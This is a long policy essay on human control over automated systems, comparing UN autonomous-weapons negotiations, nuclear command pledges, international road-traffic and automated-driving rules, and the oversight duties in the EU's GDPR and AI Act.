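Russia argues most plainly against new rules. Its delegate told the September preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war causes. Russia calls human control an important element of compliance but wants each state to decide on its forms and methods, which would leave every government free to define the principle for itself.

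US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and calls for realistic testing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. A person need not approve each strike, because the directive allows judgement to be exercised earlier, for example in choosing which targets the software may recognise.

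The commander's drone could pass this process, but only after someone had tested it and senior officials had approved it. In that respect the directive is more demanding than the September report. But the approvals are internal, and the department can rewrite its directive at any time.

In Geneva, the American delegation wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, with subgroups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The best argument for this is that states that adopt binding rules too early may adopt the wrong ones.

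India is more worried about its security and its industry. Its delegate warned against stigmatising new technologies and said that states face different security realities. India therefore wants the group to keep deliberating and opposes a parallel process elsewhere. It has two nuclear-armed neighbours, and a ban that they evaded could leave it worse off than no ban at all.

China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, meaning those that are lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all these features to fall under the ban, few armies would want one, and adding an off switch would be enough to exempt a drone. But the military powers might accept so narrow a ban. In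 September 2026 China supported further rules within the CCW, provided that everyone agreed to them. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* quotes the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who sees a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in the Chinese position.

The ICRC, which supports a treaty, argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Yet the law obliges users to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Austria, also a supporter, adds that without common rules each country will develop its own interpretation of these duties.

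This is a good answer to the claim that existing law suffices. Nobody in the talks disputes that the law of war applies, but that law does not specify how old a commander's information may be when the drone attacks. If families take shelter in the valley in the fourth hour, a cautious army will have already recalled the drone, or will not have sent it for six hours in the first place. A less cautious army will say that it took every feasible precaution. A fixed limit in hours would be arbitrary, since a limit that suits a valley may make no sense at sea. The December draft avoided that problem by telling states to set limits without prescribing the numbers.

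There is little public evidence on whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians, and even their use is disputed. The ICRC calls them a reality, while experts cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* see no evidence yet that armies use fully autonomous lethal weapons. Accurate aim helps civilians only if the weapon has identified the right target, and Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, warns in the same article that current systems do not understand context as people do. If autonomous weapons are safer, reliability standards would be a good way to prove it, so it is odd that states which see humanitarian benefits in these weapons did not insist on keeping those standards.

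All sides accept that a machine cannot bear responsibility. Opponents of a treaty can conclude that the commander who launches a drone is responsible for it, as for any other weapon. But a war crimes conviction normally requires intent or at least recklessness, and if a drone attacks an ambulance, a commander who could not have foreseen it may have shown neither. In that case the state might owe compensation, but no individual would be guilty. The commander can be held responsible in practice only if he could foresee and limit what the drone would do. Even governments that dislike the term "human control" therefore have a reason to favor predictable weapons.

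### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW parties hold a review conference every five years. The 2026 conference opened on 16 November and stopped before noon, when Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to observers taking part, including the European Union and campaign groups. According to IBTimes UK, Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end, and no other state supported the demand.

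The tactic had been used before, when Russian objections to observers turned the 2024 annual meeting into an informal one (Varella 2024, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Three campaign organisations argued in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that independent experts had been essential in clarifying the risks and the policy options. In 2026 the parties held many discussions without them. They also excluded states outside the convention, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president in protest. Because of the procedural disputes, the parties never reviewed how well they apply the existing protocols.

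Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They proposed to start negotiations and wanted to finish within a year, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots*. The United States proposed to spend five years on non-binding guidelines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that governments could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

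Early on 21 November the parties agreed on a more limited mandate. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and will recommend a legal form in 2028, according to Anews, a Turkish broadcaster. The conference president, Julien Thoni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". The new mandate still goes further than the 2023 one because the group must now write the instrument itself and not only its elements, although a voluntary code would be enough to fulfil it.

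Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. According to Anews, it repeated its call for a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the others.

Most governments say they want negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. The number rose above 95 during the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots. In October 2026, 163 states had voted for a resolution calling for negotiations in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The resolution may have far more supporters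 than the treaty mandate because voting for it commits a government to little.

It is less clear which US allies opposed a treaty. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a Guardian report, names South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as opponents of binding rules, but the same article describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or open to one. IBTimes UK, relaying the American broadcaster NPR, counts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that want a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules.

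The national statements of September, two months before the conference, resolve only part of this conflict. Turkey opposed a binding instrument outright. France suggested a mandate to negotiate, but offered to accept a different mandate if consensus required it. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument", while Britain, Japan and South Korea emphasised agreement among all parties, and none of these four specified a legal form. On that evidence, Turkey was an opponent, France was not, and the other four had not taken a side. France then tried to combine binding and non-binding measures, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, an article on a news aggregator. If that is right, journalists could easily have counted France on either side.

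The consensus rule gives Russia a veto, but it also keeps Russia and the other military powers in the talks. Singapore's delegate argued in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. Campaigners can reply that they have waited since 2014. Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. States negotiated the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions outside the CCW for a similar reason, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

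In 1995 the parties to the CCW agreed to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. But few armies had much use for such lasers, whereas many want autonomy in their drones, missiles and ships, not least because an enemy can jam the radio link to a human operator.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Without a treaty, the limits on autonomous weapons come from national policy and sometimes from a supplier's contract. Early in 2026, as Varella recounts, the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to change the terms of use for its model Claude. The terms prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the necessary oversight did not exist. When the company refused,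 the government designated it a "supply chain risk". The US military nevertheless kept using Claude in its war on Iran.

A few hours after the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The alleged wording of the contract forbids using the company's AI to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction may exclude very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, not human control over each attack, and the American delegation in Geneva was rejecting the term "human control" at about the same time.

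A government can reasonably object to a supplier that decides how its army may fight. Varella cites five academics who do not want companies to be the last restraint on unreasonable government demands, and she concludes that states need binding rules. Anthropic's refusal affected only its own product, and the Pentagon found another supplier the same day.

### The nuclear pledge

Several nuclear powers have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In a 2022 joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to maintaining "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was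 not part of either statement.

A nuclear power gives up little by making such a pledge. Political leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves, and delegating it offers no advantage comparable to that of a drone that works when the enemy jams its signals. The pledge covers one decision rather than thousands of attacks in a war, so states do not have to define autonomy or list the weapons concerned. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and neither statement is legally binding. The one strong motive for automation is the fear that a surprise attack might kill a country's leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that case.

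Biden and Xi referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could detect incoming missiles, classify the warning as genuine and recommend a response, and both governments would keep their promise as long as a person gave the order. That person might have only minutes to decide and no independent way to check the data. The 2022 statement covers more, because actions critical to "informing" a decision presumably include at least some warning and advice, but an officer who merely passes on what the software reports is also "involved".

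An incident in 1983 shows why the earlier stages matter. Soviet satellites signaled that several American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He had no authority to launch missiles, but he questioned the warning before it reached the people who did. A pledge covering only the launch decision would have allowed software to replace him.

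In December 2025, the General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain and France, the 2022 partners, voted against it, as did Russia, but China did not. The opponents may have objected because the demand extended well beyond the launch decision, or because the resolution also looked forward to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. The same day, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI in general, with the United States and Russia again opposed.

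Nobody can readily verify whether the nuclear powers keep their pledge. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether a launch computer waits for a human order. That depends on software and procedures that no state will show to a rival. Engineers could also change the software after an inspection, and even an honest disclosure might help an enemy sabotage the system. Governments could describe their procedures to each other, which would build some trust but wouldn't prove compliance. Each therefore has to rely on the others' interest in keeping people in charge. That interest is strong for the launch order but weaker for warning software, because the software might give leaders a few more minutes to decide.

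## Road traffic: a treaty duty of driver control that states relaxed

Road traffic has had an international duty of human control since 1949, while governments in the weapons talks are still arguing about whether to create one. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control" it. The 1968 Vienna Convention repeats the requirement and adds that drivers must "in all circumstances" have their vehicles under control, so that they can take proper care and carry out any manoeuvre the situation requires.

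These rules require the driver to control the vehicle at all times. National police and courts enforce them, and a driver who loses control may be fined, banned from driving or imprisoned. The United States, Japan and Canada joined only the Geneva convention, and neither convention binds mainland China.

### What the Vienna amendments allowed

By the 2010s, some cars could briefly brake or steer without the driver, which made the old wording awkward. An amendment that took effect in March 2016 declared such systems compatible with the duty of control if they met the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver could override them or switch them off. Every car still needed a driver, but a system that met the regulations no longer needed an off switch to comply with the treaty.

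A second amendment, Article 34 bis, took effect on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention*. It keeps the requirement of a driver but treats it as satisfied while an automated driving system is in use. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations on road traffic and vehicles, published the definition of such a system in *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* (2020). The system performs all the real-time functions needed to move the vehicle, including steering, monitoring the road and responding to events. It must comply with the country's own technical rules and traffic law, and with any international vehicle rules that apply, and permission to use it in one country does not extend to others.

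Article 34 bis sets no minimum level of human control, so one state could require a remote supervisor for every car and another could require none. Governments could accept the article by staying silent, because it would pass unless, within twelve months, at least a third of the parties rejected it or asked for a conference (UK government, 2021).

The wording of the Geneva convention has not changed, yet several American states allow driverless taxis. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014) that a person's ability to intervene may satisfy the convention. If so, even a binding duty of control can leave governments a lot of discretion.

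### From the driver's duty to the car's

The conventions regulate how people drive, while separate UN regulations cover how manufacturers build cars. These regulations increasingly specify what a car must do when its driver is not driving. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, was the first for a system that takes over the driving. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

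A commuter in a motorway traffic jam can turn on such a system and watch a film on the dashboard screen while the car keeps its lane and its distance. She may look away from the road, but she has to stay in her seat, belted and able to take over. When the system reaches its limits, for instance because the motorway is about to end, it signals her to take over, and the film must stop automatically, according to UNECE. If she does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds from the start of the signal and then performs what engineers call a minimal-risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on.

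The original regulation allowed this only below 60 km/h, as Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles* reported. An amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to *UN R157* (2022), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. According to the same summary, the Swiss expert called the higher speed counterproductive during the talks, and the experts from Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals either.

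Regulation 157 replaced continuous control with a duty to be available, and the next set of rules no longer requires a driver at all. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UNECE body, adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, they cover both cars in which a user must be ready to take over and cars with no such user, which must reach a safe state by themselves. They do not cover systems that merely assist a driver. Those fall under a different UN regulation, whose text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, still requires that they not impair the driver's control.

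Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also have an audited process for managing safety, test the system in simulation and on real roads, fit a data recorder and monitor the system continuously after the sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The central document is the safety case, the manufacturer's reasoned argument that the car is safe. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these elements than on pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

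### Who has adopted the global rules

The Forum voted twice on the same requirements because its members belong to two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not among its 62 parties. They voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

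As of December 2026, neither text gives manufacturers a new right to sell driverless cars. Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

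The 1998 version is already a global technical regulation, but it works only through national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, says governments should start the process of adopting all or part of it or explain in writing why they cannot. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). China had finished a mandatory national standard by June 2026 and was waiting for its approval, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), an article on the Chinese government's news portal.

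These governments could all agree partly because the rules describe what a car must achieve and leave much of the proof to its manufacturer. Even the benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver" is open to interpretation. Under draft wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers can explain how they determine and apply it, and no approach is presumed to be better than another.

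### How well drivers take over

There is good evidence, mostly from simulators, that the old duty is too demanding for someone who is not actually driving. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people drive once while watching the automated system and once while reading a newspaper. When signalled to take over in non-emergency conditions, they needed between about 2 and 26 seconds if they had been watching and between 3 and 21 if they had been reading. The median rose from about four and a half seconds to six with reading. The ten-second minimum wait in Regulation 157 would be enough for most of these drivers but not for the slowest.

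*"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold et al., 2013) compared warnings of five and seven seconds before a hazard. With the shorter warning, drivers decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. A driver may therefore have both hands on the wheel and full legal responsibility well before she has the car properly under control.

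Simulators involve no real danger, and the participants are often new to the technology. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a review of 129 studies, found shorter takeover times among people who had already experienced a takeover and longer ones among people holding a device.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 suggests that the problem isn't confined to simulators. An Uber test car detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but the software failed to predict her path. The employee who was supposed to supervise the car was looking at her phone. American investigators blamed the employee's inattention and also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its supervisors attentive. The employee later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against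 the company.

Some governments want the new global rules to better reflect this research. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, proposed that a car should hand over control only after the user has responded appropriately. The car would release the controls gradually and could take them back if the person drove unsafely (GlobalAutoRegs). This reverses the usual idea of human oversight, because the car would assess whether the person is fit to take control.

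### What the crash data show

If handovers are the weak point, one solution is to remove them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the best-documented driverless fleet. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers all its journeys without a driver up to January 2025. It compares the crashes that Waymo had to report to NHTSA with those of human drivers, matched by location, road type and vehicle type.

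Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (uncertainty range 87 to 99 per cent). Crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. The cars did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven types of crash.

The differences are large, and the study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. But Waymo employees wrote it, and the company supplied the mileage. The legal duty to report crashes makes it harder to hide bad ones, though outsiders still need to repeat the analysis. The study cannot show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. American traffic kills a little more than one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused less than one death over the distance studied. The results also may not apply in snow, in other cities or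 to other companies' cars.

University researchers found more mixed results. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared about 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of ordinary ones. The automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but their estimated risk was about five times that of ordinary vehicles at dawn or dusk and about twice as high in turns. The study had no data on how far the vehicles had driven in each situation, and many of the automated ones were test cars with a person on board. It is therefore weaker evidence about driverless taxis than Waymo's own study, although it is more independent.

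### Does less direct control save lives?

This evidence gives supporters of automated driving a strong argument. People supervise badly when they have nothing to do, and a rule that makes them responsible at every moment does not change that. The rule may even make roads more dangerous if it forces manufacturers to build a handover into cars that would be safer without one. And if driverless cars injure fewer people, each year of delay leads to injuries they would have prevented, although nobody can identify the victims.

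The crash data support only part of this. They show that a machine can replace a driver with fewer injuries in certain places. But the study compared Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, not with the same cars under a good supervisor, so it does not show whether human supervision adds safety. That probably depends on whether the supervisor must react within seconds or has time to think.

It is also hard to say how much the treaty duty slowed progress. In China and the United States, neither of which is bound by the Vienna convention, private fleets of driverless taxis more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, according to an International Energy Agency report cited by the Korea Herald. That fits the claim that strict duties hold countries back, but these two countries also have many of the companies that build the cars. The same article attributes the slow progress of earlier years to safety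 concerns and development costs. Germany, which is a party to the convention, passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2021, a year before Article 34 bis took effect.

### Where the control went

Those who want to keep a principle of human control can reply that people have only changed how they exercise control, not given it up. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes such a shift from direct control, which depends on whether a person can override the machine, to indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust its performance. The paper contrasts the Pentagon, which kept a requirement of human judgement over weapons, with the US Department of Transportation, which in 2018 stopped assuming that a vehicle needs a human driver.

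German law kept some direct human control but moved it outside the car. Every driverless vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely and approve certain manoeuvres. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how an authorised car drives itself and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for that driving, which at least avoids the outcome of the Uber case.

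The reply can be tested against tracking and tracing, the two conditions in the philosophical theory of meaningful human control. Tracking requires the car to respond to the reasons that matter. In some respects it may do so better than a tired driver, since it slows down for a cyclist every time it recognises one. But a software mistake is repeated across the fleet. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 occasions when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, some after an update meant to fix the problem. Waymo then issued a recall. No child was hurt, so crash statistics would not have revealed the failure.

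Newer software may make such failures harder to explain. Some companies now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decision. Japan warned in October 2026 that it can be difficult to tell why such a model acts as it does, or to reproduce its behaviour after an accident. It asked whether these models need their own rules (GlobalAutoRegs).

Tracing requires a person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for the result. The recorder and the safety case should help investigators find that person, but the global rules have not fully settled how to divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the company that runs the fleet. The European Commission proposed such a division in October. Britain is considering separate approval for driving systems that a supplier sells to several carmakers, but notes that suppliers might withhold information and legal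 responsibility could become unclear. The bank that bought its loan model from a vendor had the same problem.

In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as an impact from the side, so the taxi pulled over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over was meant to reduce risk, but it made her injuries worse because the system did not respond to her being under the car. Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits, and a year later the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Regulators had the power to act, but they depended on the company to tell them what had happened.

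The rules cover remote staff least. A British paper from October distinguishes four kinds: those who can disable a car, those who only watch a fleet, those who advise a car while it keeps driving, and those who steer it from a distance (GlobalAutoRegs). According to another document on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the drafting group left remote assistance out of the original texts and put it on a list for later. The new rules therefore do not specify how many cars one assistant may look after or how quickly the assistant must respond.

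When a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. The company said the surge in requests caused delays, and stationary cars blocked some junctions. The staff could easily have dealt with any one of these cars. The European Commission has since proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

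## The European Union: human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union provides for human involvement in automated decisions mainly through two laws, while international road traffic rules have gradually stopped requiring a human driver. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives rights to the people a decision affects. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the organisations that build or use certain AI systems, but its rules on human oversight do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

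### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is the regulation's own example. An organisation may nevertheless automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give her own view and contest the result. (Brazil's version of this right does not require a human reviewer.)

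The word "solely" is the rule's weak point, because a bank might avoid the rule by having an employee confirm each result, or by buying scores from another company and claiming they were only advice. The EU's highest court addressed purchased scores in December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After it sent a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

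In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A court in Wiesbaden had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because the credit agency would not owe her one and the bank generally does not know how the score was calculated. They also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

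The Court considered how much a score influences the outcome, not merely whether a person is involved. That is close to the theory of meaningful human control, but the Court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score before the decision becomes a human one. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 help a little. Under them, token involvement is not enough, and the person should have the authority and competence to change the decision. The clerk at the first of the two imaginary banks described earlier can veto recommendations but never learns how the model reaches them. She has the authority but not the competence, so her bank could not safely rely on her signature to show that a person made the decision.

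German law also restricted the use of addresses, which the first bank's model had learned to treat as a sign of risk. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, a score could not rest exclusively on address data, and people had to be told before anyone used their addresses. The first bank's model also uses income and debt, so it would comply if the bank notified its applicants. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this German provision was compatible with Article 22.

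The second bank deliberately automates its small loans, so it would need one of the exceptions, and a rejected applicant could ask for a person to reconsider her case. Article 22 does not specify what that person must know or how long the review should take. But in February 2025 the Court strengthened the applicant's position in a case about an Austrian mobile phone contract. It ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must let an authority or court weigh that claim.

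National data protection authorities enforce Article 22 and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. They sometimes reject complaints, as the Hesse authority did in June 2020 with the one OQ had made in October 2018. The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's summary *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

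### What the provider must make possible

The AI Act requires that people be able to supervise high-risk systems properly while they are in use. These systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. Both banks' loan models are high-risk. A provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can exempt a listed system if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, but it must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Act does not allow this exemption for systems that profile people, as loan models do.

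Article 14 is addressed mainly to providers. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text on its website, requires them to build oversight measures into the system where feasible, identify measures that the user organisation can carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The system must enable the people who oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

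The people overseeing an AI system must understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. A weekly table of refusals by postcode would give the first bank's clerk a chance to spot the model's bias against a neighbourhood.

Human overseers must remain aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. Article 14 of the AI Act does not require them to overcome it, so a provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how an authority could enforce such a duty. Enforcement is difficult because nobody can inspect a person's awareness as they would a log file, and someone who knows about the bias may still have it.

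They must be able to interpret the output correctly, with suitable tools, for instance a display of the factors that lowered an applicant's score.

Human overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The clerk formally has this power, but with 300 files in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds per file to decide whether to use it.

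Finally, they must be able to intervene or halt the system "in a safe state", using a stop button or similar control. This is easy for a loan model, since lending staff can take over the applications, but harder for machines that move. The Cruise taxi that pulled over with a woman trapped underneath shows that designers can misjudge which state will be safe.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Two reviewers who each accept 30 per cent of false matches would both accept the same false match 9 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but more often if the same lookalikes fool both.

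National or EU law can waive this double check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if it considers the check disproportionate. A false match can lead these authorities to arrest or deport someone, so the exception may remove the safeguard where people need it most. However, the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match that a system finds in recorded footage.

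Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a person to approve each decision, so the second bank might well satisfy it with its weekly reviews and its power to suspend the model. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, however, each refusal is an automated decision that needs an exception. The first bank can argue that Article 22 does not apply because the clerk approves its decisions, but her ignorance of the model counts against the bank under the AI Act.

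### What the deployer must do

A provider can make oversight possible, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must appoint the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

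Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, and employers must inform workers before using one in the workplace. Before a bank uses AI to assess creditworthiness, it must examine the likely effects on fundamental rights and describe its oversight measures. But it can meet its duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules of financial law.

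"Support" is the most useful word here for the clerk, because she could hardly have it with 96 seconds per file and no explanations. But Article 26 sets no maximum caseload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A vendor that adds a warning to the clerk's screen still cannot reduce her caseload, which her bank controls.

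A 2026 amendment weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they need only take measures to support it. The stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent and trained remains.

### Who checks, and what a failure costs

For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider checks its own system before selling it. Among these uses, only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body. For products such as medical devices, the AI requirements become part of whatever assessment the product already needs.

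National market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards. For banks, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group provides both, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions to the first category include systems provided by the police and by financial institutions. Separate rules apply to the general-purpose models themselves. The AI Office can enter business premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties until a company complies.

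A provider or deployer that neglects its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. National law determines the details.

None of this money goes to the rejected applicant. She can complain to an authority and, in some cases, ask for an explanation of AI's role in the decision. But the Act gives her no claim for damages, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal for a separate law on AI liability. For compensation, she has to rely on the GDPR or national law.

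### The delay

The duties concerning lending, hiring and the other listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts will apply from 2 August 2028. The Act's main regime no longer covers machinery, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

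The oversight duties will apply to systems already on the market before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. If the first bank's vendor launches its model in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, the vendor and the bank might never have to comply with Articles 14 and 26. But lenders do retrain their models, and it is unclear when retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

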